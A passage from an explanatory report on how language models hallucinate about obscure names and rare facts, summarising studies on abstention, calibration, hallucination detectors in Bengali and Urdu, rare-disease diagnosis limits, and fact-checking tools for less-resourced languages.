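| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 14% | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

The wording of a question greatly affects some models' answers. "When was X founded?" implies that X exists, and many models answered as if it did. GPT-OSS wrongly confirmed the existence of 5% of the invented names but supplied a date for 56%. Asking first whether a person or organisation exists can therefore help, though not with every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly on the existence question as on the others, and the small Llama model did slightly worse on it than on dates.

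The spread between models is even larger. On the full set of concepts, average hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, a model of similar size. Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. Rates in the Qwen 3 family generally fell up to 14 billion parameters and then rose sharply at 32 billion, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a far higher rate than the 8-billion one. A larger model may have been trained on more of the fragments that make up the invented names, and so treat more of them as familiar, but nobody has tested this explanation.

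Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated about invented medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model. But the legal model SaulLM hallucinated about invented legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model it was built on.

The two reasoning models in the table, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, had high rates on every question except the one about existence. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning helps a model recall stored facts, but these models differ from the others in more than reasoning. More reasoning also lowered GPT-OSS's rate on dates, from 56% at low effort to 38% at medium effort. However, at medium effort only about half of its attempts at those questions produced an answer before running out of space, so the two rates cover different sets of questions.

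A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it declines to answer more often in general. The models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on common, real ones.

An abstention can also contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found false or invented information in 11. When asked about a non-existent "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that it knew of no well-documented event of that name, but then described the grounding of a Delta aircraft, an event the researchers marked as invented.

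The rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. For example, one invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is a skin inflammation, so a model could sensibly explain the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug, but the test counts that explanation as a hallucination unless the model hedges. Human raters also found the invented names less specific than rare real ones. The set leaves out entries likely to be people, so it does not directly test how models respond to an invented official. Still, the models' abstention rates on invented concepts were positively correlated with their rates on rare real ones, so the results probably apply to real but obscure subjects too.

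### Abstention and confidence on rare facts

Real questions with known answers test more directly whether a model expresses more doubt where it makes more errors. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the third of PopQA questions whose target entities had the most Wikipedia page views with the third whose entities had the fewest.

The researchers told the model in the prompt that it would score 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked for a confidence between 0 and 1, and listed principles such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. After each "I don't know", the model had to give its best guess anyway, so the researchers could tell whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

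On rare facts, 80.1% of GPT-4o mini's answers and forced guesses together were wrong. It had withheld 71.5% of the wrong ones and 14.7% of the right ones. Its abstention rate on rare facts was therefore:

0.715 × 0.801 + 0.147 × 0.199 = 0.60

The same calculation for common facts gives 0.38. Comparing the two shows how far its doubt kept up with its errors.

| GPT-4o mini | Common facts | Rare facts |
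|---|---|---|
| Wrong if forced to answer everything | 47% | 80% |
| Abstained | 38% | 60% |
| Wrong among the answers it gave | 32% | 57% |

GPT-4o mini abstained more on rare facts than on common ones, by 22 percentage points, but its underlying error rate was 33 points higher. More than half of the answers it gave about rare facts were wrong. It separated right guesses from wrong ones better on rare facts, but it had so many wrong answers about them that it still gave many. On common facts, it withheld only 58.2% of its wrong answers and also withheld more of its right ones. For GPT-5 mini, by contrast, the added principles made it withhold more of its wrong answers about rare facts but also more of its right ones.

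The models' stated confidence was also less reliable on rare facts. Among the answers GPT-5 mini gave under the same prompt, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 8 points for common facts and 25 for rare ones. For GPT-4o mini, the gaps were 26 and 51 points.

In one study, the models' stated confidence barely changed. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, gave four models a customer's 30 most recent interactions and asked for ten recommendations, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. The items had to come from a catalogue of films, local businesses or toys, but the models could not look up the catalogue. The share of recommended items missing from it was 0.6% to 2.7% for films, 12% to 39% for businesses, and 49% to 61% for toys, most of which were obscure products.

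Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 for every combination of model and catalogue. The models were therefore underconfident about films, where nearly every title was real, and overconfident about toys by 24 to 43 points. The toy results were also worse for customers whose next item was less popular. For these customers, the share of recommended titles found in the catalogue fell from 52% to 28% for Mistral Large and from 50% to 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with almost no change in confidence. Discarding the lowest-confidence recommendations reduced the share of titles missing from the catalogue by at most 1.65 points at any cut-off tried.

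Ravikumar suspects that the models, when asked for their confidence, rated how well an item suited the customer rather than how likely it was to exist. A prompt that asked specifically about the catalogue changed the ratings inconsistently. For businesses, it raised Llama's average confidence from 75 to 86 and lowered Claude's from 67 to 53, although both models' recommendations became more accurate. Someone who wants to know how sure a model is that the village official exists should ask exactly that, since a model asked only for its confidence may rate something else.

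### Choosing between famous and obscure names

Fame can also mislead a model that has to choose between names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tested this with several versions of the same multiple-choice questions, which differed only in how famous the wrong options were. With randomly chosen wrong options, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.8%. When all three wrong options were more famous than the right answer, their scores fell to 58.7% and 55.4%. Some weaker models' scores hardly changed. Llama 3 8B scored 44.9% with random wrong options and 45.5% with more famous ones, perhaps because a globally famous name can be easy to rule out.

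The models' confidence scores did not help identify these errors. Across 22 open models, average confidence was between 54% and 59% whether the model picked an obscure name or a famous one, while accuracy was 45% for obscure picks and 3% for famous ones. The researchers deliberately made most of the famous options wrong, which exaggerates the difference in accuracy, but a useful confidence score would still have been lower for the famous picks.

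When "none of the above" was the right answer, models also chose it only 11% of the time, and chose the most famous name 34% of the time. Random guessing would have chosen each 25% of the time. If someone asks which of four people awarded the road contract, and three of them are national politicians, a model may favour a politician without sounding any less sure. Asking an open question avoids suggesting the famous names.

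### How post-training makes errors look certain

A third measure of doubt is the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer. Chatbot users do not normally see it, but software can use it to flag doubtful answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with the versions their developers had trained further as assistants. They asked each model 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose words had an average probability of at least 95%.

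The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the assistants made between 560 and 2,061. Within each pair, the assistant made 10 to 35 times as many as the base model.

Part of that increase arises because the assistants were confident more often, including when they were right. Mistral-7B, for example, gave 2,378 right and 97 wrong answers at this level of confidence before the extra training, and 4,133 right and 1,366 wrong ones afterwards. The share of its confident answers that were wrong rose from 3.9% to 24.8%. Across the five pairs, the base models were well calibrated at this level of confidence, with between 2.6% and 3.9% of these answers wrong, but the assistants were not, with between 10% and 26% wrong.

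This fits the theory that well-calibrated base models must get some rare facts wrong. When a base model makes these errors, it spreads its probability over many possible answers, so software can detect its uncertainty. Much of this signal disappears after post-training. On PopQA questions, confident errors were most frequent for subjects with 10 to 10,000 page views a month. That wide range excludes the most famous subjects and is where one would expect names to be familiar but facts to be missing.

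Asking a model the same question again rarely exposes a confident error. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that had led to a confident error, 68% of the errors kept recurring as the same false answer. A method that detects errors from disagreement between repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51, close to chance, on the assistants.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the change to the models' parameters rather than the chat format in which users ask questions, though their own figures are less clear. In three pairs, they gave the assistants the questions as plain text to complete. The assistants still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the parameters matter. But removing the chat format also eliminated 47% of Mistral's confident errors, 59% of Qwen's and 83% of Llama's.

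Different training can reduce the problem. Developers often train assistants on pairs of answers, teaching them to prefer one answer in each pair. The researchers limited how strongly this training could favor the preferred answer when the model was uncertain. In Mistral-7B, this cut confident errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method, without lowering the model's scores on general reasoning tests.

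### Whether instructions and incentives help

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. The simplest change is to tell the model to reply "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the effect varies greatly between models. Zong and colleagues found that without this instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of PopQA questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With it, the model answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those answers wrong. Llama 3 8B, given the same instruction, answered only 0.2% of the questions, too few to be useful.

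The longer prompt, with points, confidence and principles, was less drastic. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. Compared with a prompt that scored right and wrong answers but offered nothing for "I don't know", the longer prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's error rate among answers by 11.9 percentage points for rare facts and 11.1 for common ones. For GPT-4o mini, the reductions were 7.8 and 5.3 percentage points. The prompt therefore helped at least as much with rare facts as with common ones, although rare facts also had more errors to remove.

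The models did not respond to the points as a careful gambler would. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, or 2*p* − 1. Abstaining earns 0.4. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when:

2*p* − 1 > 0.4, or *p* > 0.7

A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right, and answered so as to maximise its score, would be right on more than 70% of the answers it gave. GPT-5 mini was right on 64% of its answers overall and 47% of those about rare facts.

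Harsher penalties for wrong answers barely helped. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini abstain unless it was more than 99% sure. In a version without the principles, 41.8% of its answers were wrong with the small penalty and 42.5% with the large one. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 points lowered that share to 28.5%. With a reward that large, the best policy is never to answer, but the model still gave 68% of the correct answers it could have given. Prompt writers should therefore expect explicit credit for abstaining to help more than warnings about mistakes.

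A prompt cannot make up for knowledge that is almost entirely missing. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, the full prompt reduced the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong only from 87.3% to 87.1%.

The best evidence that models can express doubt when they should comes from plainly unanswerable questions. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Fifty of them concerned facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, and the models tended to state exactly 25% confidence on these questions. They were right more often than that, so if anything they were too cautious. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by far the worst calibrated of the 15 overall,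 was slightly underconfident on these questions.

The study also supports using reasoning. It measured calibration by the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Guessing every answer with 25% confidence would score about 0.188.

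The wording of the kiosk question makes it obvious that a model is unlikely to have the answer. A question about the village official's birthday is worded like one about a president's, so the model has to rely on whether the name seems familiar. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on another group of questions that look answerable, those asking for an exact word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.

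## Screening out wrong answers before relying on them

A user, or a company that runs a chatbot, can screen a model's answers before relying on them, in addition to any abstaining the model does itself. A program called a hallucination detector scores each answer, and only answers with a good enough score go through. In some tests, these detectors rank right answers above wrong ones almost as well in Bengali as in English. But a much larger share of the answers they let through are wrong in Bengali, because the model makes more errors in that language.

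### Ways to flag a probable error

One kind of detector is a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it answers. Developers mark a set of answers right or wrong, save the activations behind each one, and train a small neural network to predict the marks from the activations. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed chatbot, because its developer does not release the activations.

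Checking agreement between repeated answers requires only text. Software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and compares the main answer with the others. The answers should all name the same town if the model has stored the village official's birthplace, and several different towns if it is guessing. SelfCheckGPT is a widely used method of this kind.

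Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers but groups them by meaning, so "Ibadan" and "The official was born in Ibadan" count as the same answer. If a share *p* of the answers falls into each group, the entropy is:

−Σ *p* ln *p*

High entropy across the answers suggests guessing. If all ten answers name the same town, the entropy is 0. If five name one town, three a second and two a third, it is 1.03, and if all ten name different towns, it is 2.30.

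The simplest screen is a confidence threshold, which passes only answers that score above a cut-off. The score can be, for example, the model's stated confidence or the probability it assigned to its own words. Good calibration does not guarantee that a threshold will work, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still do a poor job of giving wrong answers lower scores than right ones (*Does System One Transfer?*, 2026). For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

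*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, the best classifier on activations had an AUROC of 0.82, but the weakest method that used activations had only 0.56. A score based on word probabilities reached 0.76, a version of SelfCheckGPT 0.74, stated confidence 0.68 and semantic entropy 0.63. The ranking changed with the task and the model.

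Methods based on repeated answers fail when a model repeats the same error, as Huang and colleagues found assistants often do. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) therefore pooled answers from several models, using about 40 per question in total. Across 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, pooling gave a higher AUROC than the team's best member alone in 92% of cases, but the average improvement was only 1.8%. The average improvement over the median member was 5.6%. The tests covered reasoning and general knowledge and did not separate famous subjects from obscure ones. Pooling might suit obscure subjects, since models that lack a fact are unlikely to make the same wrong guess unless they all learned from the same misleading page.

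### Detectors in Bengali and Urdu

The strongest evidence that hallucination detectors remain reliable where models do not comes from Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* They gave five tasks to four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three tasks required a short answer naming a place's capital, country or official language. Each had about 2,500 questions, many of them obscure, such as the capital of Irion County in Texas. The other two tasks, which had no Urdu version, were multiple-choice tests in science and the humanities.

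The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and classifiers trained on the models' activations. The classifiers used activations from the model's last layer at the first token of each answer. The researchers trained each classifier on 80% of the answers to one task in one language and tested it on the remaining 20%. The table gives averages over the four models for one of the two versions of the classifier.

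| Task | Accuracy: English | Bengali | Urdu | AUROC: English | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 26% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Countries | 78% | 28% | 27% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 38% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Science | 61% | 42% | – | 0.80 | 0.66 | – |
| Humanities | 66% | 42% | – | 0.79 | 0.62 | – |

The models' accuracy on capitals was 49 percentage points lower in Bengali than in English, while the detector's AUROC was 0.05 lower. On official languages, the detector did slightly better in Urdu than in English. SelfCheckGPT was weaker overall but also fairly stable, with an AUROC on capitals of 0.74 in English, 0.66 in Bengali and 0.67 in Urdu.

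Datta and colleagues suggest that detecting a wrong answer is easier than writing a right one. A model writing Urdu has to choose each token from a large vocabulary it has rarely encountered, while a detector chooses between two verdicts in any language. They report that the entropy of Mistral-24B's first token, a measure of its uncertainty, rose from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu on the capitals task. The entropy of a detector's verdicts on the country task rose only from 0.30 to 0.34. These results fit their explanation but do not prove it, because a detector's verdicts can have the same entropy in two languages and still be wrong more often in one of them.

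### Comparing the two losses fairly

Comparing the fall in AUROC directly with the fall in accuracy understates how much the detectors lose, because guessing gives different scores on the two scales. A model that guesses scores close to 0% at naming capitals, but a detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. The English detector for capitals was 0.29 above guessing, so a fall of 0.05 removes 17% of that advantage. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing gives 25% accuracy. The next table measures every score from the level guessing would give and shows how much of that margin is lost outside English.

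| Task and language | Loss in accuracy above guessing | Loss in AUROC above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Bengali | 64% | 17% |
| Capitals, Urdu | 66% | 31% |
| Countries, Bengali | 64% | 6% |
| Countries, Urdu | 65% | 15% |
| Official languages, Bengali | 62% | 3% |
| Official languages, Urdu | 53% | none (a 9% gain) |
| Science, Bengali | 53% | 47% |
| Humanities, Bengali | 59% | 59% |

The detectors' performance still drops much less than the models' on the short-answer tasks, but about as much on the multiple-choice tests. Lucky guesses are a likely reason, since nothing in a model's activations would distinguish a lucky guess from a wrong answer. Mistral-7B got 23% of the Bengali science questions right, no better than chance, and its detector had an AUROC of 0.52. Llama-70B got 64% of the same questions right, and its detector had an AUROC of 0.75.

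Datta and colleagues summarise their comparison with a ratio of the two changes, on a logarithmic scale:

log₁₀(change in accuracy / change in AUROC)

Both changes are absolute and measured in points out of 100. For Mistral-24B on Bengali capitals, accuracy changed by 51 points and AUROC by 1, so the score is log₁₀(51/1), or 1.71. A one-point change in AUROC is well within the noise, and a two-point change would have halved the ratio, so the highest scores are a poor measure of how much sturdier a detector is.

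Some of the AUROC figures are also uncertain because the test sets contain few right answers. Mistral-7B answered only 5% of the Bengali country questions correctly, so its AUROC of 0.83 was calculated with about 25 right answers. Translation and grading errors in the dataset add to the uncertainty.

*MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) found a clearer decline. It built a more elaborate classifier on activations and tested it on questions and answers translated from English. With Mistral-7B on one dataset, the classifier's AUROC was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bengali and 0.79 in Amharic, for which the model had seen very little text. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the AUROC was about 41% lower in Amharic than in English. However, the translated answers were not the model's own, so this test is further from normal use than Datta and colleagues' was. In both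 studies, detectors kept much of their value in Bengali, and the Amharic result suggests they lose more in languages with even less data.

### Moving a detector to another language

The good results in Bengali and Urdu depended on about 2,000 marked answers per task in the same language. Datta and colleagues also trained classifiers on English answers alone and on all five languages together. The table gives the average AUROC on capitals for the version that uses the output of the model's attention layers.

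| Training answers | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

In Urdu, the detector trained on English was barely better than guessing. The researchers explain how this can happen even when both languages contain a clear signal. Suppose a classifier uses a single number from the model's activations. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 and right ones around 5, so a cut-off at 0 separates them. In Urdu, wrong answers cluster around 10 and right ones around −10. The same cut-off still separates the two groups, but the detector gets almost every answer wrong because the groups have switched sides.

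Detectors sometimes still work in a new language. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested six models and found that detectors could transfer between English and Arabic for some of them, including Phi4-mini and Ministral. In these models, activations in the two languages overlapped substantially. A user needs marked answers in the new language to find out whether a particular model is like this. None of these three studies included Yoruba, so anyone screening Yoruba answers about the village official would first have to collect and mark some.

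### Why equally good detectors protect unequally

Even if a detector worked equally well in every language, the answers it passed would not be equally safe to rely on. Llama-70B answered 86% of the questions about capitals correctly in English and 37% in Bengali. Suppose a detector passes 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones in both languages.

| Out of 1,000 answers | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
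| Right before screening | 860 | 370 |
| Right answers passed | 645 | 278 |
| Wrong answers passed | 35 | 158 |
| Share of passed answers that are right | 95% | 64% |

The detector passes 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones in either language, so passing it triples the odds that an answer is right. Those odds rise from about 6:1 to about 18:1 in English, but only from about 0.6:1 to 1.8:1 in Bengali. To make passed answers as reliable in Bengali as in English, the detector would have to pass only 2.4% of wrong Bengali answers while still passing 75% of right ones.

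Screening narrows the accuracy gap from 49 points to 31. But a Bengali answer is 4.5 times as likely to be wrong as an English one before screening, and 7 times as likely afterwards. These figures also assume that the detector works equally well in both languages, whereas Llama-70B's actual detector for capitals had an AUROC of 0.80 in English and 0.69 in Bengali.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that letting a model answer only when it is confident can widen accuracy gaps between groups. Average accuracy usually improves at the same time, so the problem stays hidden unless someone checks each group. The method could work well on models that are equally accurate for every group when they answer every question, but models are seldom equally accurate across languages.

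Using a single confidence threshold for all languages adds another risk. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) cites evidence that training a model to follow instructions in well-resourced languages raises its confidence in low-resource ones without a matching gain in accuracy. A threshold chosen using English answers would then let through too many wrong answers in low-resource languages. A stricter threshold for Bengali could help, but it would let fewer Bengali answers through.

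### The ceiling on selective accuracy

Giving up coverage also has limits. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked these out for rare diseases in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They used published records of real patients, each listing the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and a confirmed diagnosis. Language models received the findings and returned a ranked list of up to five possible diseases, with a confidence for each. The researchers compared ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000, with less rare ones. Most results come from a sample of 2,000 patients, 939 of whom had ultra-rare diseases.

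| System | Right first diagnosis: less rare | Right first diagnosis: ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7% to 41% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| Five medical models | 36% to 47% | 3.6% to 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the small models, ranked the right ultra-rare disease first for 4.6% of patients, or 46 out of 1,000. If a hospital used only the 10% of answers the model was most confident in, it would accept 100 diagnoses for those 1,000 patients. Even if a perfect confidence score put all 46 right diagnoses among those 100, only 46% of the accepted diagnoses would be right.

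The same reasoning works for any system. If it is right on a share *p* of *N* cases, it has *pN* right answers. If it answers a share *c*, it gives *cN* answers. The number of right answers among them cannot exceed either figure, and dividing by *cN* gives:

selective accuracy ≤ min(1, *p*/*c*)

A target accuracy *t* is therefore possible only if *p* is at least *t* × *c*. For 50% accuracy at 10% coverage, a model must be right on at least 5% of all cases. None of the eight small models was, and the highest accuracy they could reach at that coverage ranged from 7% to 46%. Recalibrating the confidence or replacing the detector cannot help, since neither creates new right answers. The hospital can switch to a more accurate system, accept fewer answers or settle for a lower target. It can also count an answer as right if the correct disease appears anywhere in the top five, in which case the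 limit rules out four of the eight small models instead of all of them.

A high AUROC does not remove the ceiling. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's stated confidence separated its right and wrong ultra-rare diagnoses with an AUROC of about 0.90, using a slightly looser definition of a right answer. Yet among the 16% of cases where it was most confident, only 16% of its diagnoses were right. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same top confidence to so many patients that even the strictest usable threshold accepted its diagnoses for 92% of patients, and only 5% of those diagnoses were right.

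The three DeepSeek configurations were accurate enough to raise the ceiling to 100% at 10% coverage. Using their stated confidence to select a tenth of patients gave roughly 69% to 79% accuracy when ties in confidence were resolved in the model's favour. When ties were broken at random, only one of the three configurations still reached 50%. Jiang and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, but the DeepSeek results show that the ceiling comes from low accuracy and that better models can avoid it.

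### Starting from a search tool

Jiang and colleagues also tried a system that starts with a search tool instead of a language model. The tool compares the patient's findings with stored profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. It ranked the right disease first for 31.4% of less rare cases and 25.6% of ultra-rare ones, a much smaller drop than any language model had.

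Its top score was a poor guide to whether the first disease was right. A patient with many recorded findings gets high scores for many diseases at once, so each disease's score combines a part *b* that all the diseases share for that patient and a part *r* specific to the disease. Subtracting the second-best score from the best removes the shared part:

(*b* + *r*₁) − (*b* + *r*₂) = *r*₁ − *r*₂

A result is more trustworthy when a patient's top two diseases score 40 and 25 than when they score 90 and 89, because the gap between them is wider. On the full set of 4,780 ultra-rare cases, accuracy was 45.8% for the tenth with the highest top scores and 81.0% for the tenth with the widest gaps. Exomiser, a tool clinicians already use, showed the same pattern when it ranked genes from findings alone. It was right on 13.3% of ultra-rare cases overall and on 29.0% of the tenth with the widest gaps.

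The retriever's accuracy is uncertain because one curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records, and the same curator wrote many entries in the disease profiles. Some patients were therefore compared with profiles based partly on their own case reports. Removing the most direct overlap cut the retriever's accuracy on ultra-rare cases from 49.4% to 25.6%. A stricter control, which probably also removes some legitimate evidence, cut it to 5.2%, below all three DeepSeek configurations. Under that control, only 12.3% of the retriever's most confident tenth of answers were right, even though 5.2% overall is just enough to pass the ceiling test for 50%. On 243 ultra-rare cases compiled by three other groups, the retriever scored 23.0%, which supports the upper part of the range from 5.2% to 25.6%, but its accuracy varied by group from 0% to 53.8%.

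Patients with few recorded findings got no benefit from the confidence marker. The system marked no diagnoses as confident for the 217 patients with one or two findings, compared with 24.6% for patients with more than 15. Yet its accuracy on those 217 was 19.4%, not far below the 24.0% for patients with 8 to 11 findings. The gap between the top two scores grows with the number of findings, so patients with very few could not get the marker even when the first diagnosis was right.

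Having few cases also makes it hard to verify a threshold. Jiang and colleagues estimate that guaranteeing 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases, more than five times as many as their whole collection contains.

### Rare diseases and thinly documented ones

A disease's prevalence does not measure how well it is documented, so these results do not directly show that a lack of reference data caused the errors. The size of the drop also depends on whether each patient or each disease is given equal weight. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disorder, accounts for about a third of the less rare cases. The small models were 9 to 25 times as accurate on less rare diseases as on ultra-rare ones when patients were weighted equally, but 2 to 6 times as accurate when diseases were.

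To separate the effect of rarity from that of documentation, Jiang and colleagues used the number of patients with each disease in their collection as a rough measure of how much people have written about it. When they compared only diseases with the same number of patients, 95% of the gap in accuracy between less rare and ultra-rare diseases remained. When they matched each less rare disease with an ultra-rare one of similar frequency, the gap grew slightly, to 107% of its original size. But the matching produced only 13 pairs, and the number of patients in one collection is a poor substitute for the number of mentions in training text. They conclude that their controls limit how much of the gap documentation could explain but do not rule out documentation as a cause. They also cite a competing study, based on published case reports, which found that accuracy did not decline with prevalence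 and attributed the differences it did find to how often medical papers mention each disease.

They interpret the retriever's steadier results as a sign that the language models failed to use evidence in the patient's findings. Another explanation is that the retriever had a written profile of every disease, while the language models had to rely on what they learned in training, which covers little-documented diseases less well.

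## Checking a claim in a less-resourced language

A fact-checker who receives the accusation against the village official has to decide whether it is worth checking, find out whether anyone has checked it before, gather evidence and reach a verdict. Software can help with each step, but it needs different data in the claim's language for each one. Failures in the early steps are the hardest to notice, because a claim that the software never picks out gets no verdict.

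### Spotting a checkable claim

Newsrooms receive far more posts than their staff can read, so software picks out the statements worth checking. Developers train it on sentences that people have labelled as check-worthy or not. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) assembled 123,722 such examples in 16 languages for *MultiCW*. They count a claim as check-worthy if it has consequences for the public, is disputed, could change opinions or behaviour, or comes from an influential source. They exclude opinions, common knowledge and claims that matter little if false, such as a shop's closing time.

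These criteria favour well-known subjects. A corruption charge against a head of state easily meets them. Software trained on such examples might score the same charge against a village official as trivial, though the study did not test this.

The dataset is nearly balanced across languages, but before balancing it had 47,395 informal check-worthy posts in English and 29 in Ukrainian. Eleven of the 16 languages had no informal examples of claims not worth checking. The researchers filled these gaps by machine-translating English posts, so a good score on informal Ukrainian text largely measures performance on translated English.

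Models trained on these examples did better than 15 general language models that received only instructions. They also worked well in Italian, Macedonian, Burmese and Dutch, which were left out of the training data. Yoruba is not among the 20 languages. To estimate how many claims the software misses, a newsroom working in Yoruba would need Yoruba speakers to read a sample of the posts the software rejected.

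### Matching a claim to earlier fact-checks

False claims often reappear in new wording or another language, so the next step is to look for an existing fact-check. Matching software turns each post and each fact-check into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then returns the fact-checks whose numbers are closest to the post's. This requires a collection of fact-checks and a model that represents the post's language well.

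MultiClaim, a database built for this research, contains about 206,000 fact-checks in 39 languages, according to *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025). The number of fact-checks in a language depends heavily on where fact-checkers work. Using an extended version of MultiClaim, Hyben and colleagues started with 152,702 formal check-worthy claims in English, 20,456 in Slovak, 11,040 in Hindi and 329 in Bulgarian. Slovak had more claims than Hindi despite having far fewer speakers, about five million.

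In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI is already helping fact-checkers* (2024), fact-checkers described problems with using AI in less-resourced languages. At MythDetector in Georgia, staff labelled a post as false, and a matching tool that had not been trained on Georgian looked for similar ones. The tool could find posts that mentioned the same politician or news outlet, but it mismatched posts about the same theme, so staff had to read through the results themselves. A name looks much the same in every post, but recognising a theme requires a model to represent what Georgian sentences mean. MythDetector could not share its data, so the error rate is unknown.

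GhanaFact, a fact-checking organisation in Ghana, would not use AI for its fact-checks. Its founder doubted that tools built mainly on European and North American content could handle local nuances, and pointed out that Ghana has more than 100 local languages. Norwegian fact-checkers, by contrast, found ChatGPT an excellent translator, though it occasionally replied in Danish.

*fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Rastogi, 2025) describes a fairly small system entered in a 2025 contest that covered other languages. The system placed the right fact-check among its first ten results for 92% of posts when the post and fact-check were in the same language, and for 80% when they were in different languages. Matching across languages probably matters more for small languages, since a claim circulating in Yoruba may have a fact-check only in English.

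If the software misses an existing fact-check, the claim looks new and someone has to check it again. A wrong match can do more harm, because a tool that relies on names might attach an old "false" verdict to a new, true accusation against the same official. Better matching cannot help if nobody has ever checked a claim about the official.

### Finding evidence

When no one has already fact-checked a claim, software has to find relevant documents and pick out the sentences that bear on it. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages, including Yoruba and Twi, a language widely spoken in Ghana. The health claims come from World Health Organization articles that people translated from English. For claims about culture and news, native speakers worked from Wikipedia pages and news reports written in each language.

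The researchers scored search models from 0 to 1, giving more credit when relevant text ranked higher. On health claims, AfriE5, a model for African languages, scored 0.298 in English, 0.287 in Swahili and 0.172 in Yoruba, its lowest result. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general multilingual model, did worse in both English (0.207) and Yoruba (0.104). AfriE5's score is low even in English, which means that much of the difficulty is unrelated to language.

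Culture and news documents were easier to find than health documents, which suggests local subjects are not always harder to search for. But the annotators wrote every claim from a document they already had, so the test leaves out subjects nobody has written about.

Azime and colleagues also asked language models whether a supplied document supported a claim, refuted it or contained too little information to tell. The models were unreliable in the African languages, but a little data helped. Adding three worked examples to the prompt improved the performance of one model, AfriqueQwen-14B, by up to 43%, and training on the task raised accuracy by up to a further 26%.

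Major fact-checking contests still leave out most less-resourced languages. CheckThat!, an annual contest, offers two of its three 2026 tasks in Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish. The organisers plan to add low-resource languages, according to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026).

### Verdicts on real claims

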